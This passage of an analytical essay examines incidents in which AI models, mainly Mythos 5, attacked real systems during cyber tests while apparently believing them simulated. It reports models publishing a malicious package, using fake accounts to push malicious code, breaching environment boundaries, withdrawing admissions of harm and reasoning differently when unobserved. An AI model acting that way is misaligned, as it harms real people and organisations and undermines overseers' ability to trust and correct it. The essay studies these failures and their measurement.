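The model's answers to questions also changed in a way that the evidence doesn't explain. At around action 70, shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of replays that its actions might affect real systems. The rate fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400. It jumped back to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript for the second time. The model's answers seem to have depended partly on its record of what it had already done.

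### The false instruction

In all seven runs, the models were told they had no internet access, so it was reasonable for them to doubt at first that anything they met was real. Whether it was reasonable to keep doubting depends on how much evidence they saw that it was real.

Suppose an agent begins with a probability of 1 in 1,000 that its surroundings are real. It then sees four independent signs, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of "real" become

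(1 / 999) × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 10 to 1

The probability rises from 0.1% to 1% after one sign, 9% after two, 50% after three and 91% after four. An agent that starts from 0.1% each time it considers a sign gets 1% every time and dismisses all four. To reach the right answer, it has to start each update from the result of the previous one.

Mythos 5 more or less dismissed the signs of the real internet one at a time. Early in its run, it noticed one such sign and wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the year on the computers was 2026. The date was poor evidence of a simulation, because people use a model after its training data ends, so the model should expect a later date in real use.

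However, the signs may not be independent. The internal research model concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and a good enough replica would reproduce every sign at once. If 1% of simulations were that faithful, the four signs together could be at most 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, and the probability of "real" would stay at about 9%. This is the best defence of the models' conclusion, but it does little to justify what they did, because a 9% chance of attacking a real company is still far too high.

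The instruction also can't explain the differences between the models, since Opus 4.7 received it too and recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 made a similar mistake in a differently designed test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it used fake accounts to pressure a software project's volunteers to accept malicious code. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model reasoned that these people were part of the simulation while describing other users in the same conversation as real. Since AISI intended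 the model to be online, a false statement about internet access presumably didn't contribute to the mistake.

### An expectation formed in training

Anthropic suggests that its models may have learned in training to expect simulations. Many of its training environments are simulated or otherwise cut off from the real world, so a model that can't tell whether its environment is real may tend to treat it as simulated.

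This would be a case of label shift, with "real" and "simulated" as the two labels. If 999 of every 1,000 training episodes of some kind were simulated, an agent that started with a 1 in 1,000 probability of "real" would be well calibrated in training. If half of such episodes were real in deployment, the agent should start at 50%, and one piece of evidence ten times as likely in a real episode as in a simulated one would raise the probability to 91%. An agent that kept its starting probability from training would need four independent pieces of such evidence to reach 91%.

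There is some evidence that Mythos 5 had used this excuse in training. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, it did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks, and in some, flaws had made the intended solution unavailable.

But in the affected families of tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in it, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the excuse. Late in the training of Opus 5, a newer model that did better in most later tests, the figure was 0.21%. A model could still learn to expect simulations because it met little else, even if it never used them as an excuse. However, the early Opus 4.6 presumably met many simulations too, and it never claimed to be in one.

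A direct test would train copies of one model on different shares of real and simulated tasks, much as Çetinkaya and colleagues trained coordinators on different fires. Anthropic reports no such experiment. It did compare the final Mythos 5 with a version that branched off midway through training and was given more alignment tasks, such as impossible ones where only accepting failure earned a reward. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the branched version averaged 2.8 and the final model 4.1. This shows that the choice of training tasks matters, but the versions differed in how much they practised respecting limits, not in how much of their training was simulated.

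### Biased reasoning

Anthropic's main explanation is that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing the task. The best support comes from an experiment in which researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the model had taken those actions because it mistakenly expected the internet to be simulated, correcting that expectation should have changed how often it took them.

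Telling Mythos 5 outright that the computer it had reached was on the public internet was effective. It never published the package by its original route in the replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Its answers also depended on factors unrelated to whether the internet was real. The share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

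Part of the problem may be that a model is harder to stop once it has started acting. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. The AISI incident shows a similar pattern. Infobae reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut the share of replays in which it attacked from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted proof that the people were real.

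AISI's investigators reached a similar conclusion. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated versions of their test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

The internal research model was also biased, but it spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and seems to have taken the question more seriously. Fresh copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be real, while the model itself had judged 31% to be real. But when researchers inserted a statement that the target was real into its reasoning, it always stopped. When they gave it a permitted way to abandon the task, it always did so within four turns of finding that its assigned target was gone. Being unable to complete or leave the task may have given it a reason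 to believe it was in a replica.

These experiments are limited because another model invented the computers' responses in the longer replays, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic also found signs of hidden doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity in 19% of the actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, but the tool used for this can produce false explanations. The false instruction probably explains how the belief began, and biased reasoning is the best available explanation of why Mythos 5 kept acting on it. The influence of simulated training is plausible but untested.

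### Why Anthropic revised its July account

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the false instruction had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they met were simulated. It based this claim on the models' written reasoning. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone, and explained that it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly.

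In its July account, Anthropic also found it somewhat encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three described, stopped on its own when it recognised a real company. Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and replays of that moment justified the warning, because the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

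Anthropic has arranged for METR to investigate all four incidents. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's publications on Anthropic in the following weeks covered other topics. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on a report Anthropic wrote in August. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November METR report as separate from its investigation of the incidents. Irregular was also investigating, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Most of the evidence about the seven runs therefore comes from Anthropic, which built the models, although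 it has published the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

### What the incidents show about frequency

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, which turned out to contain the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These numbers, and those from AISI's test, give very different rates:

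| Runs or transcripts counted | Total | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's second scan | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Those with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 1 in 5 |

Anthropic's three rates describe almost the same events, and none of them measures how often a model will attack a real system when it has the chance. That rate should be calculated only from runs in which a model had been given a task that involved attacking a system, had internet access by mistake and had run out of legitimate options, because a transcript in which the model couldn't reach a real system is no evidence that it would have left one alone. The rate would be 10% if there were 70 such runs, and 0.01% if there were 70,000. AISI's figure is closer to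 such a rate, but it covers one model in one test.

The scans could also have missed cases. The second scan found everything the first had found, which is reassuring, but both relied on AI to search the transcripts and may have missed the same cases.

The seven runs are also far from independent. Four of them involved the same task and the same company. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, and two of the models got online by the same unintended route. The incidents therefore count as close to a single observation when estimating how often test environments are accidentally connected to the internet. They are somewhat better evidence of how models behave once online, because they cover four models, but all four models came from one developer.

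Incidents at Google or Meta in tests from the same partner would also add more to the evidence about models than to the evidence about test environments. Suppose three developers each had an incident with one partner's tests, and the correlation between the incidents was 0.8. The design effect would be 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the three incidents would count as 3 / 2.6, or about 1.2, independent ones. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* lists an incident involving Meta's model Muse Spark among similar cases. Counting it as a separate case would require knowing who built the test, what the instructions were and whether the model thought its target was simulated.

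The AISI incident is more independent because a different organisation built the test, but it involved Mythos 5 again. In July, models from a different developer, OpenAI, entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. But they broke out of a closed environment through an unknown software flaw, while Claude used a connection that was already open. The OpenAI incident is another case of agents leaving a test environment, but not necessarily of agents mistaking the internet for a simulation.

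Press coverage is an even worse guide to how often such incidents happen. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page lists 16 reports under its entry for the malicious package, all about the same run.

### The simulated replication

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation. The task could be solved only by going outside its stated scope, and an AI auditor controlled the environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

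The two newer models did better on this test than Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%, so there is no steady trend. In a related test, Anthropic gave models ordinary coding tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing the boundary of their environment. By Anthropic's own figures, the rate of attempts to cross it was 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to try.

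These percentages don't predict rates in real use. The auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often such situations occur in deployment. If one agent session in 100,000 combined an impossible task with unclear limits, a harm rate of 82% would produce about 8 harmful sessions per million. If one in 1,000 did, the same rate would produce 820. Mythos 5's result also varies with the test. The model misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios in a later test for that behaviour. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the later test's rates don't estimate everyday behaviour either.

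The replication is also limited because the models were right to think that it was a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake. A model's harm rate therefore depends on how often it reaches that conclusion and what it does next. Suppose a model calls the replication fake in 60% of runs and does harm in half of those, for a rate of 30%. If the real internet is more convincing and the model calls it fake only 10% of the time, the rate falls to 5%. If momentum in a long run raises the share to 90%, the rate is 45%. The replication can't show which rate is closer to the real one online. No model in the replication did harm after saying that everything was real, although Opus 4.7 had done harm on the real internet after saying that its target was real.

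Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even when a model says that it is in a simulation. They found invalid justifications in models from several developers, most prominently in Mythos 5. Their recommendation is sensible for judging whether a model is capable of such behaviour, since Mythos 5 gave similar excuses when its targets were real. However, the rate of such behaviour in simulations does not establish how often it would occur with real targets.

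XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may become more reckless, while one that thinks someone will judge its conduct may become more careful, and a model in a test can think both. Researchers could separate the two effects by telling some copies that their surroundings are simulated and others that their surroundings are real, then telling half of each group that nobody will review what they do.
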